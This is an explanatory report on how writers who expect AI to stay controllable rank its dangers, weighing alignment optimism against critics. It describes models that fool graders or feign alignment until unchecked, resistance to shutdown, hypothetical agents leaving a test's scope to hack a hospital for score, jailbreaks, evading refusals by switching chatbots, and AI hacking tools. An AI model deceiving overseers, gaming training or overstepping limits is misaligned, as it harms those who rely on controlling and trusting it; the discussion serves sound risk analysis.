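# What Writers Who Expect AI to Stay Under Control Name as Its Main Danger

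## Who these writers are and what counts as a ranking

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often centers on one scenario, in which people build a system more capable than themselves and lose control of it. Several well-known writers think this is unlikely. Some of them think developers will easily make even very capable systems do what they intend. Others expect AI to remain a tool, like electricity, that people adopt slowly and keep under control. Hardly any of them conclude that AI is safe. They worry about what people will do. Criminals and terrorists could use it, governments and firms could gather power through it, a rival state could get ahead, regulators could hold it back, and employers' ordinary use of it could erode jobs and institutions over the years.

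The writers disagree about which of these dangers is the main one, and few have ranked them explicitly. A reader usually has to infer a writer's ranking from remarks in essays that are mostly about something else. This requires some care because the writers do not all mean the same thing by "AI", or even by "alignment".

### Three groups of writers

Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Matthew Barnett are alignment optimists. They accept that AI may exceed human ability, but they expect alignment to be fairly easy. Alignment means getting a system to try to do what its developer or user intends. All three wrote for an online debate in September 2023 about whether governments should pause AI development. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good, hosted it. According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral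 Codex Ten, everyone involved, including the optimists, thought AI dangerous and possibly world-ending.

At that time, Belrose led research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science. Oregon State University's February 2024 profile *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope took up AI research because he feared that "the default path" would end badly, and that the research calmed him. By then he put the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%.

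Late in 2023 Belrose and Pope published a joint essay, "AI is easy to control", on the website AI Optimists. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) replied at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and the comments on his reply are the best place to find out what sort of AI the two had in mind. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, commented that he could not tell. He shared their optimism if they meant language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about systems far beyond that. Ryan Greenblatt pointed him to a passage in which Belrose and Pope claim that "even superhuman AI" will remain much more controllable than humans, because each generation of controllable systems can help to control the next. Byrnes objected that most of the essay would fail if developers came to train AI in some substantially different way from today's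 language models. Belrose flatly denied this. She thought the arguments held for almost any system whose developers can adjust its inner workings directly. Their claim therefore covers a broad range of AI systems, with no obvious upper limit on capability.

Barnett fits the group less well. He is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy, so the AI he has in mind can do what an employee does. His contribution to the 2023 debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warned that a temporary halt might become a lasting ban. His most recent major text on the subject, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It opens by remarking that Mechanize's critics expect the company's work to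 destroy the world. Yet in an online exchange about the same institute, Barnett put the chance of doom this century below 20%, which is lower than the 80% or more he thought several of its staff would give but could still be much higher than Pope's figure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists from Princeton University. Narayanan was a professor and Kapoor his doctoral student when they wrote their main text, "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they call electricity and the internet normal too. They mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that its large effects will take decades, since firms and institutions change slowly even when the technology does not. Their historical model is the electric dynamo,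 which barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their factories around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they reject "superintelligence" as people usually conceive it. They think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see few real tasks on which AI alone would far outperform those people. They offer this view as the median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to predict what would follow the world they describe. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission in an account of risk.

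The third group, the techno-optimists, believe that it is best to build and spread technology fast and that restraint is the greater danger. Their main representative in this report is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Andreessen sees AI as a computer program like any other, with no goals and no more chance of coming alive than a toaster. He still considers it important because he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

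Belrose and Pope think alignment is a problem that developers can solve. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection outside the model, in the institutions and security systems around it. Andreessen doesn't think machine motives are a problem at all. These positions differ enough that someone could accept any one of them and find the other two naive.

Andreessen also tells his readers to discount AI safety researchers' warnings because the researchers are paid to give them. He closes by saying his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers. If salaries and grants are a reason to discount what someone says about AI, so are investments and a stake in a company that sells automation, though none of these affects whether the person's arguments are sound.

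### One break-in, several dangers

The terms for the dangers are easy to confuse, but one example can show how they differ. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away.

Perhaps a criminal rented the agent and told it to break in so he could lock the patient records and demand a ransom. That is misuse, which is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. The agent was aligned with its user because it did exactly what he intended, and making it more obedient would only have helped him.

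In a version without the criminal, a technician sets the agent to test an insurance company's defences, with the company's permission, and a corrupted list of network addresses sends it to the hospital instead. This is an accident, because a fault caused it, nobody intended it, and the agent was not overriding anyone's instructions.

Now suppose that the list was correct and the technician had told the agent to stay inside the insurer's network, but it entered the hospital's network anyway because a password stored there would help it finish the test. This is misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor also count cases where the system follows an order too literally, such as a robot that runs red lights or steals paperclips because a user told it to fetch some "as quickly as possible". It is called catastrophic misalignment when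 an advanced system causes a disaster on the scale of a civilisation in this way.

The line between misuse and failed alignment is not always this clear, because developers and users can want different things. People "jailbreak" chatbots by wording their requests so that the model produces what its developer tried to forbid. Belrose and Pope regard a jailbreak as one more way for humans to control an AI. Marks replied that the developer has plainly failed to align the model, even if the attacker has succeeded. Both descriptions seem right, and the same jailbreak can count as misuse or as a failure of alignment, depending on whether one considers the user's intent or the developer's.

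Andreessen uses "AI alignment" to mean the effort to stop AI from producing hateful or false statements, which he regards as censorship. He is therefore attacking a different activity from the one Pope says he studies.

Systemic risks are large-scale social harms that can arise without a break-in and without any AI system malfunctioning or disobeying anyone. For example, if every hospital in a region handed its network to the same AI supplier over ten years and let go the staff who used to run it, the supplier could then charge whatever it wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of systemic risks includes entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

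Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. Paralysing one hospital would fall far short of this, whoever was at fault. But a terrorist might cause an existential catastrophe by engineering a plague with an AI that always obeyed him. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this point in a talk on artificial superintelligence. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that such AI will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they found a rogue AI implausible. So if one of the writers above thinks misalignment is very unlikely, we can't conclude that they think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in some other way.

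### How to read an order out of an essay

Narayanan and Kapoor have a principled reason for not publishing a numbered list. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its odds from experience, and that no adequate theory exists for deriving them. The other writers each give a figure for at most one danger. These writers all regularly rank dangers without probabilities, in three ways that are not equally informative.

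Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. His essay is the nearest thing in this literature to a complete ranking, because he also assesses other dangers. He dismisses as unreal the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, cause mass unemployment, or bring about crippling inequality. He accepts a fifth fear, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. His ranking therefore puts China first, misuse second, and everything else at or near zero.

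Andreessen ranks China first, but in his passage on censorship he writes that how AI "is allowed to operate" will matter "perhaps more than anything else has ever mattered". He does not explain how these two claims fit together. He may see speech codes as a threat to AI and China as a threat from it, but he does not state that distinction.

Saying that one group of risks matters more than another is a weaker claim than naming the greatest risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", by which they mean dangers such as misuse and misalignment. This does not rank the eleven or so risks within the systemic group, so it is not evidence that they fear inequality more than surveillance. The comparison also applies only if AI is normal technology. And "more important" cannot simply mean "more deadly", since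 they think systemic risks are unlikely to be existential.

Elsewhere in the same essay, they make a smaller, more specific comparison. They call the concentration of power in a company so large that its errors could bring civilisation down with it "a bigger problem than the possibility of AI accidents". They also describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, but that ranks the risks by uncertainty, and even the most speculative risk could be enormous if it turns out to be real.

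Belrose provides an example of an exclusion, the least informative kind of statement. As Byrnes quotes it, her essay with Pope puts the risk at 1% and calls it "not the dominant source of risk in the world". This implies that some other risk is dominant but doesn't identify it, and that risk need not involve AI. Byrnes took the figure to cover human extinction from future AI in general. When a reader asked Belrose why she had not answered the first part of his critique, she replied that the number "excludes misuse-flavored failure modes" and that she had therefore considered that part out of scope.

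She said only that the 1% does not count misuse. That is compatible with a misuse risk of 10% or of a tenth of a percent, so it doesn't show that she considers misuse the greater danger. She may also have excluded some cases of misalignment. The relevant part of Byrnes's critique describes developers who build AI systems with powerful aims of their own, out of rivalry or ideology or just to see what happens, and then lose control of them. Most of those cases are misalignment under the definitions above, even if the developers were foolish. If the 1% leaves them out, it covers a narrower danger than most readers would assume, and is weaker evidence that misalignment belongs at the bottom of the list.

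A writer's choice of topic is weaker evidence of how they rank dangers than any of these statements. In his essay for the 2023 debate, Pope argues that AI will be easier to control than people are and cheapest to develop for those who are already rich, so control will tend to move to large organisations. This does not show that he ranks centralisation first, because the debate was about pauses and he was pointing out a side effect that a badly designed pause could worsen. His stated purpose is to highlight the potential for centralisation, and he does not weigh it against terrorism or unemployment.

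The profile from Oregon State University comes closer to a ranking. It describes over-centralisation as one area where Pope thinks the public should be more concerned than it is, but a danger that gets too little attention may still be smaller than one that gets enough. The profile also says that his "greatest trepidations" concern the effect of AI on social dynamics. However, "greatest" is the reporter's word, and "social dynamics" includes censorship and the freezing of moral progress as well as who has access to the technology. It is fair to infer that Pope worries more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own, but it would be a guess to say that he ranks centralisation first.

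The same caution applies to Barnett's essays. His argument that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good is a judgement about a policy, and it could be correct even if pauses were a minor worry next to bioterrorism. In the 2025 essay he says which danger he doubts, but not which one he fears most.

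## Why these writers put catastrophic misalignment low

Belrose and Pope, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Andreessen all think an advanced AI is unlikely to cause a disaster against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Their three arguments are separate, so a flaw in one doesn't weaken the others.

### What gradient descent can remove

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers start with random weights and choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error, and by how much. In a process called gradient descent, the training software moves each weight a small step in the better direction and repeats this until the error stops falling. Each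 step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Belrose and Pope build their case on this procedure. Going by the passages that Byrnes quotes from their joint essay, and by Belrose's own contribution to the 2023 debate, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain.
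2. Gradient descent acts on the whole network, including any hidden plan, and tends to turn circuitry that does not improve the score into circuitry that does.
3. A secret plan to harm people does not improve the score.
4. Training will therefore tend to remove such plans.
5. Each generation of controllable AI can help people to control the next.

They conclude that AI will stay controllable even at very high levels of capability.

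Much of the appeal comes from a comparison with raising children. Parents cannot adjust the connections in a child's brain. They set an example, reward and punish, and most children still grow up reasonably decent, so developers with far better tools ought to do at least as well. Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. He argues that children turn out kind mainly because evolution gave them innate drives such as compassion, and that crediting parents for this is about as odd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. He agrees with Belrose and Pope that the drives are simple, perhaps a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what the lines are. The human ratings that developers use in training capture the preferences of adults rather than these drives. Byrnes thinks this removes one reason for believing AI is safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

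Nate Soares, co-author of the book that Barnett and his colleagues attack, disputed the claim about reading the network. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he wrote that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Byrnes illustrates the gap by comparing a language model with an aeroplane. If an aeroplane keeps pitching to the left, its designers can soon find out why, but if a language model keeps answering "apple" where one might expect "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades. Soares also expects that researchers who learn to understand networks will discover how to make them more capable before they discover how to align them, and that somebody will use the first discovery without waiting for the second.

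Pope replied in the comments that Soares, who had admitted to skimming the essay, had misread it. He wrote that access to the weights matters because a method that adjusts a system from the inside controls it better than one that acts on it from the outside, even if the person using the method has no idea how the system works.

Pope is right about what the argument says, but his reply makes the score more important. If developers don't need to understand the network, the outcome depends on whether the score measures what they want, because gradient descent removes only what makes the score worse. Sam Marks raised this in the comments on Byrnes's reply. He agreed that developers have advantages with neural networks that parents lack, and that comparisons with biological evolution mislead, but he worried about the difference between answers that are good and answers that look good to the people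 grading them. Suppose human graders mark software written by an AI. If a program with a well-hidden bug gets a higher mark than one with an honest note about an unsolved problem, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produced the hidden bug. Marks also gave the example of an AI that learns that a "thumbs-up" button determines its reward. In training, a press of the button and a happy user always go together, so it isn't obvious which of them the AI will come to value.

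He also feared that such habits might appear suddenly. Training cannot reward a model for fooling its graders until the model is clever enough to fool them, so honesty in smaller models is weak evidence that the first model able to fool its graders will be honest.

Pope answers part of this. He told Soares that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a system that is growing more capable will become aligned before it is able to destroy civilisation. In his essay for the 2023 debate, he also argued that training favours short chains of computation, because a network can fit in a short chain in more ways than it can fit in a chain that takes up its whole depth. A model that works out that it is being trained and what its trainers want, then pretends to want it, would need a longer chain than a model that simply does the task. This is a serious argument,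 but it rests on a theory of what networks find simple, and Marks did not trust anyone's understanding of that enough to treat the argument as strong evidence. It also does little to solve the problem of the thumbs-up button, since "the button was pressed" and "the user was happy" may be equally simple for an AI that understands both.

### AI that keeps learning

Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain than like the language models of 2023, whose weights were fixed after training. It would keep changing its own weights as it thought and acted. People can hold a secret desire for years without millions of other thoughts erasing it. He suspects this is because brains revise their desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, and an AI built similarly might also keep secret desires. Belrose and Pope point out that developers can reset an AI's memory and run the same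 test thousands of times, but such experiments would be less reliable on an AI that learns continuously, because every experience changes it slightly.

Belrose answered that developers can test the learning too, by letting the AI learn for a while in different settings and watching what happens. Learning of this kind is known to be unstable, but she thought the instability would damage the AI's abilities as well as its alignment. A critic would have to explain why it would damage alignment much more, and in ways that testing would miss. She also said developers can do things to an AI that they can't do to a person, such as cutting its reasoning short, forcing it to explain itself in ordinary language, or returning it to an earlier state.

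Kaj Sotala, another commenter, agreed with her about the newspaper. He said that anyone who had spent a year observing his mind from the inside would still understand him pretty well after he had read the news. Byrnes granted that but thought a newspaper was the wrong comparison. He expects companies to want AI that works like a startup founder, who has to learn a new mix of subjects for every venture (his example combines rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness) and never stops learning. That raises the question of whether an AI's values can drift over years in a job nobody tested it for.

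Belrose's tools would help with this only if someone kept using them for as long as the AI was working. Some of them would also make the AI less useful to its owner. Returning it to last year's state, for example, erases everything it has learned since, which may be what the owner is paying for.

### Whether one generation can vouch for the next

The argument so far concerns a system that people can still supervise. For AI well beyond human ability, Belrose and Pope rely on each controllable generation helping with the next. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's reply, thought this works only if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense, so that it really is trying to do what people want.

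Even without knowing a new model's goals, developers might be able to monitor and audit it closely enough to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, while still getting a lot of useful work from it. This would fail in a case Greenblatt described, where every AI smarter than a human pretends to be aligned until its work is too difficult for a human to check, then turns on its controllers. Each generation would look fine up to that point, and its safety research might look fine too, because no human could check it. Successful tests of earlier generations would then give no assurance about the first one that nobody could test.

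Greenblatt is fairly hopeful about using AI of roughly human ability to speed up safety research. But he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at around 15% on the default path, even for systems with exactly human abilities, because companies will want to run enormous numbers of them at high speed. He also wondered whether the speed-up would be large enough, since making the next step safe might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that AI working on safety would be racing against equally fast AI working on everything else.

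Marks called this probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He accepted that there were reasonable hopes for the method, but he wanted a concrete plan and an argument for it beyond the feeling that gradual improvement ought to work. Without these, he thought an estimate below 1% for the risk from this step alone was too low. That seems fair, because although the generation-by-generation argument is a good reason to expect developers to have help, it gives much less reason to think the help will be enough.

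Byrnes also objected that somebody will build a dangerous AI even if a safe method exists. Belrose argued in response, in an online exchange about the essay, that good people have kept rogue people more or less under control for thousands of years, and that good AI should be able to do the same with rogue AI. A critic brought up the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans. Belrose conceded that the evidence on whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage is mixed, but she weakly expected defenders to win, mainly because she thought power would become more centralised. Her reassurance about misalignment therefore depends partly on centralisation, which Pope wants people to worry about.

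### Trust that a system has to earn

Narayanan and Kapoor don't need any theory about what training does to a network's motives, and they expect alignment of the model itself to play a very limited role. Their argument starts from the gap between capability and power. They accept that AI's capabilities will keep growing, but an AI can cause a catastrophe only if somebody gives it power or it manages to take some. It has roughly these steps:

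1. Organisations give an AI system consequential work only after it has proved itself in less important work.
2. A system that misreads instructions or oversteps its limits will show this early, while the damage is small.
3. Deception, in which a system behaves well only under test, is an engineering problem that developers can work on like any other.
4. Organisations can also limit what a system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do.

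A badly misaligned system is therefore unlikely to reach a position where it could do catastrophic harm. In their example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone wanted them quickly would never get to run a factory.

Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is strongest on the last of these steps. They complain that debates about control consider only two extremes, leaving safety to the AI or having a human approve every action, and they list many alternatives from cybersecurity and engineering. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent pay its bills. Without knowing whether the agent is honest, the hospital could give it access only to the billing account, stop all payments automatically if the daily total passes a limit, have a simpler and more reliable program check each invoice, and hold every transfer for a day so that a clerk can reverse it.

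They also have evidence that organisations are slow to trust AI where mistakes have serious consequences. With colleagues, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit another crime, to make decisions about them. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could extend each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Cruise, which took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

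Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples support the opposite conclusion. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its own validation. In use, the tool missed two thirds of cases because it had relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to have. Narayanan and Kapoor use these examples to explain why organisations are cautious, but in both cases the faults passed testing and appeared in use, even though nobody was trying to hide them. An AI that could tell a trivial task from an important one, and behaved differently in each, would be harder to catch, and Soares expects that a capable AI will find plenty of ways to tell a simulation from the real world.

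The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the claim about caution. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look at the most conservative organisations, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its first example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" on X after an untested update. Grok's owners briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital committee's approval.

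This is good evidence that people adopt AI without much testing, but weaker evidence that they give it power. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger case about the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated, are better than anyone at using AI, and apply their newest models to their own research straight away. If a model does something consequential before it has proved reliable, it will probably be at one of these companies.

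### Wanting without being alive

Andreessen argues that AI has no reason to turn on anyone. Living things want to survive and compete because billions of years of evolution made them that way, he says, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Evolution has not made it want anything, so he considers the fear a category mistake. This is the first reply to public fears in his a16z essay, and he treats it as close to decisive.

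Films tend to give machines human resentments, but running on a computer does not make a program want to dominate people. In a more careful version of this argument, Pope says that natural selection among AI systems would be very weak compared with developers' direct control over training.

The danger that Byrnes and Soares have in mind does not require an AI to be alive, or to want things in the way an animal does. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself chess, isn't alive, but it picks moves that lead to checkmate and blocks moves that would prevent it. It plays equally well whether or not we call this wanting. Byrnes uses "want" in this practical sense. He imagines an AI that pursues some result in the world by planning, finding unexpected solutions and inventing tools, much as a person might try to get out of debt. People will build such systems because they are useful. Almost any result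 is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve after being switched off, so a capable enough system may resist control even when its goal is quite ordinary. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Andreessen could reply that a program's owners choose what it pursues. Whether a program is alive has no bearing on that claim, which is about alignment and needs an argument like Belrose and Pope's to support it.

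### A break-in as a test case

A variation on the hospital break-in described earlier helps show where each of the three arguments is strong and where it is weak. In the original case, a technician told an agent to stay inside an insurer's network, but it entered the hospital's network because a password there would help it finish its test. In the variation, an AI company runs the test to measure how well its agents can hack, and hundreds of them take part and share what they find.

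The company finds out when the hospital complains. It reads the messages the agents left, which show that they were trying to get a better score in the test, not to make money or gain lasting control of the hospital's computers.

Such a break-in would be nowhere near catastrophic. It would weaken Andreessen's argument most, because programs with no life and no evolutionary history would have worked together to hack a hospital that was not part of their task. He could correctly point out that the company had told them to hack, but it had also told them to stay inside the insurer's network.

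The score would be the awkward detail for Belrose and Pope, who claim that gradient descent clears away motives nobody asked for. Marks worried that training would produce AI that cares more about its score than about the work, and these agents would be an example. One test could not show what training had put into their weights, but the case would fit Marks's worry better than Belrose and Pope's claim. The cooperation also matters because developers who plan to have AI supervise AI need the supervisors not to join in.

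An optimist could fairly reply that the agents were pursuing a better score and made no bid for power. The company could also read what they had written to each other, which investigators can rarely do with human conspirators, and could restore them to an earlier state. Belrose argued in 2023 that AI will sometimes misbehave and that safety comes from noticing, correcting and trying again. Here a developer would get a clear look at a serious fault while the harm was still limited. But the hospital noticed the problem before the company did, which makes this reply less reassuring.

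Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions had a mixed record in 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is very close to what they predicted, since a system overstepped in testing and the organisation withheld it from the public at some commercial cost.

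In the hospital case, though, the agents harm an outside organisation during a test. The idea that a system must first prove itself in minor tasks assumes that it is safe to fail at those tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor list access controls and monitoring, but here the access controls fail and the monitoring is too slow. They could answer that this calls for tighter controls and faster monitoring, which are engineering problems of the kind they describe. That is probably right for agents like these, but whether it stays right depends on how much more capable the next ones are and how soon they arrive.

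### How much time there is to correct mistakes

All the arguments that rely on correcting mistakes hold only if there is time to correct them. In her essay for the 2023 debate, Belrose wrote that almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in capability that leaves little time to find and correct faults. She opposes a pause in AI development partly because she thinks it could cause a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoff, so they see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe.

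Belrose's main reason is that returns to computing power diminish. A network's error follows a power law, falling in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and α is a small positive number. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as much computing power. If α were 0.05, that would be 2^20, or about a million, times as much. She adds that abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models turn out to develop gradually when researchers measure them properly.

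This is a good argument against a jump from computing power alone, but a weaker one against a jump from better methods, since the power law describes what happens when the method stays the same. The worry about fast takeoff is mostly that AI will take over the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and considers it its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

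Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research already depends heavily on AI, and that its role will probably keep growing gradually, without a single moment at which everything changes. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but it forecasts very steep growth and argues that continuous change can still be dangerous.

Belrose's position has the same ambiguity. In the exchange about her essay with Pope, she called a sudden runaway improvement ludicrous. But she also agreed with a forecast that AI would go from matching human professionals at almost all mental work to far surpassing them in less than a year, provided that "far" meant something like five times better. She did not count this as a fast takeoff in the relevant sense. Perhaps she is right, but a year is not long to find a fault in one generation of AI, understand it, and correct it before the next.

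The evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development is hard to interpret. When the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, AI was already writing 30% of Microsoft's code, according to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and 62% of programmers in a survey the group cites were using AI to help them code. The group expects such figures to keep rising. But they measure how much people use AI to write code, which is only one part of research, and they don't show how much faster AI improves as a result.

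Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means more progress. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, while a single network design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the last decade. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could get stuck in this way, but sees this as a risk in every field.

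Narayanan and Kapoor could cite AI's growing role in research as evidence of the gradual change they predicted. The AI Futures Project could reply that rapid acceleration would look the same at first. Deciding between them requires knowing whether each generation of AI arrives sooner because the last one helped build it, and neither lines of code nor numbers of papers can show that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment and hardly at all from its development, so even a great acceleration in research would not matter much directly. The supposed break-in shows a gap in this argument, because agents that stray outside a developer's own test can do damage before any hospital, bank or government has decided to use them.

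## Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states

An AI that does what people want will also help those who want to do harm, unless someone prevents it. Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI this way. They don't see this as a reason to hold the technology back, because they think other defences can deal with the threat.

### Why the user has the last turn

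Pope's account of jailbreaks helps explain why an obedient model is open to misuse. In his essay for the 2023 debate, he describes a developer who trains a chatbot never to insult anyone, and users who look for wording that makes it do so. The developer retrains the model to resist that wording, and the users find another. When Pope wrote, one popular jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", had reached its eleventh version. Because the model typically obeys whoever acted on it most recently, Pope denies that jailbreaks show AI to be hard to control. He compares people who think they do with someone who watches a ping-pong match and decides that the ball has a built-in tendency to reverse direction.

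This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears that the model has aims of its own. But the more easily a model takes direction, the more useful it is to anyone who has it, including criminals, and the user nearly always directs it last. The developer trains the model, and the user types his request afterwards. If the developer has published the model's weights, the user can retrain the model too, and the developer has no later chance to change that copy.

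Some attackers don't need a clever jailbreak to misuse chatbots. Engadget's *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways* describes a February 2026 attack on government databases in Mexico, in which hackers passed output back and forth between Claude and ChatGPT. When one chatbot refused to help, the other often helped.

In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into networks. Its developer said he meant it for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. One reason was that these models showed no observable guardrails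 when users framed a request as penetration testing.

### What the writers would do about it

Misuse is the only one of the five fears that Andreessen accepts. In the a16z essay, he argues that nobody can keep AI away from bad people. He says it is easier to obtain than plutonium because it is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free online courses, and he thinks stopping its spread would take something like a world government monitoring every computer. He would therefore enforce existing laws, which already prohibit hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon. Legislators can ban any harmful use that turns out to be legal. He would also use AI for defence. For example, he would counter fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people prove which videos are real.

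Law enforcement works best against criminals the police can reach. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records and used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, in most of the attacks. But iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) also links the tool to a Chinese espionage group, whose members probably have little to fear from a foreign prosecutor, and a terrorist who expects to die has even less to fear. Even in the Korean case, the arrests came after the records had been stolen. Andreessen recognises this difficulty and says that prevention should come first, so his answer relies mostly on defensive AI.

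Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have AI, but they have a more detailed argument about where the defence should be. It has roughly these steps:

1. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context.
2. The model usually doesn't know the context.
3. Restrictions on the model will therefore either block a lot of legitimate work or fail to stop a determined attacker.
4. An attack still has to land somewhere, such as an inbox or a DNA supplier's order desk, and defences already exist there.
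5. Those defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and AI can make them stronger.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, at the places an attack would hit. They don't object to training models to refuse, which they think makes misuse somewhat harder for casual offenders, but they wouldn't rely on it.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the risk real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they would no more class bioterrorism as a danger of AI than as a danger of the internet, where people can already look up a great deal about bioweapons. They still think governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would be glad if fear of AI led them to spend more. They object to treating bioterrorism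 as a new danger and then guarding only against the use of AI in it.

Belrose weakly expects defence to win and prefers to stay fairly close to the odds from the historical record. That record is some evidence, but it comes from a world in which one dangerous person could usually do only limited damage. A critic will say that AI could change this, and we can't tell from the record whether it will.

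### Stopping a phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password. Suppose a criminal wants to steal from a hospital. He has an AI scan social media for people in the hospital's accounts department, pick out those who have posted a lot about themselves, and write one of them a friendly email that appears to come from a supplier and mentions a late invoice. The email links to a fake login page. When the clerk types her password there, the criminal's software uses it to enter her account.

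A real supplier might ask for the same email, and many honest businesses search social media. The harm comes from how the criminal combines these steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only the criminal's own software contains the combination. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's other searches, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because anyone who successfully attacked the model could then get a lot of personal data.

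They go a little too far in saying that none of the steps is malicious in itself, since their list includes using stolen passwords to exploit someone's account. They also say little here about the company that runs the model, which may be able to see a pattern across an account's requests even if no single request looks suspicious. It should notice, for example, an account that requests a thousand invoice reminders from a thousand different suppliers. In August 2025, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Anthropic reported that it had identified hackers using Claude for large-scale theft and extortion. But a company can watch only the models it hosts. A criminal can divide the work between several companies, as the hackers in Mexico did, or run a downloaded model on his own computers.

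Much of the work therefore falls to the hospital and its email and software suppliers, who can use checks that don't depend on how well the email is written. A filter can check where the message came from and where its link leads, and the browser can block the fake page. If the hospital's system also requires a code from the clerk's phone, the password alone won't open the account.
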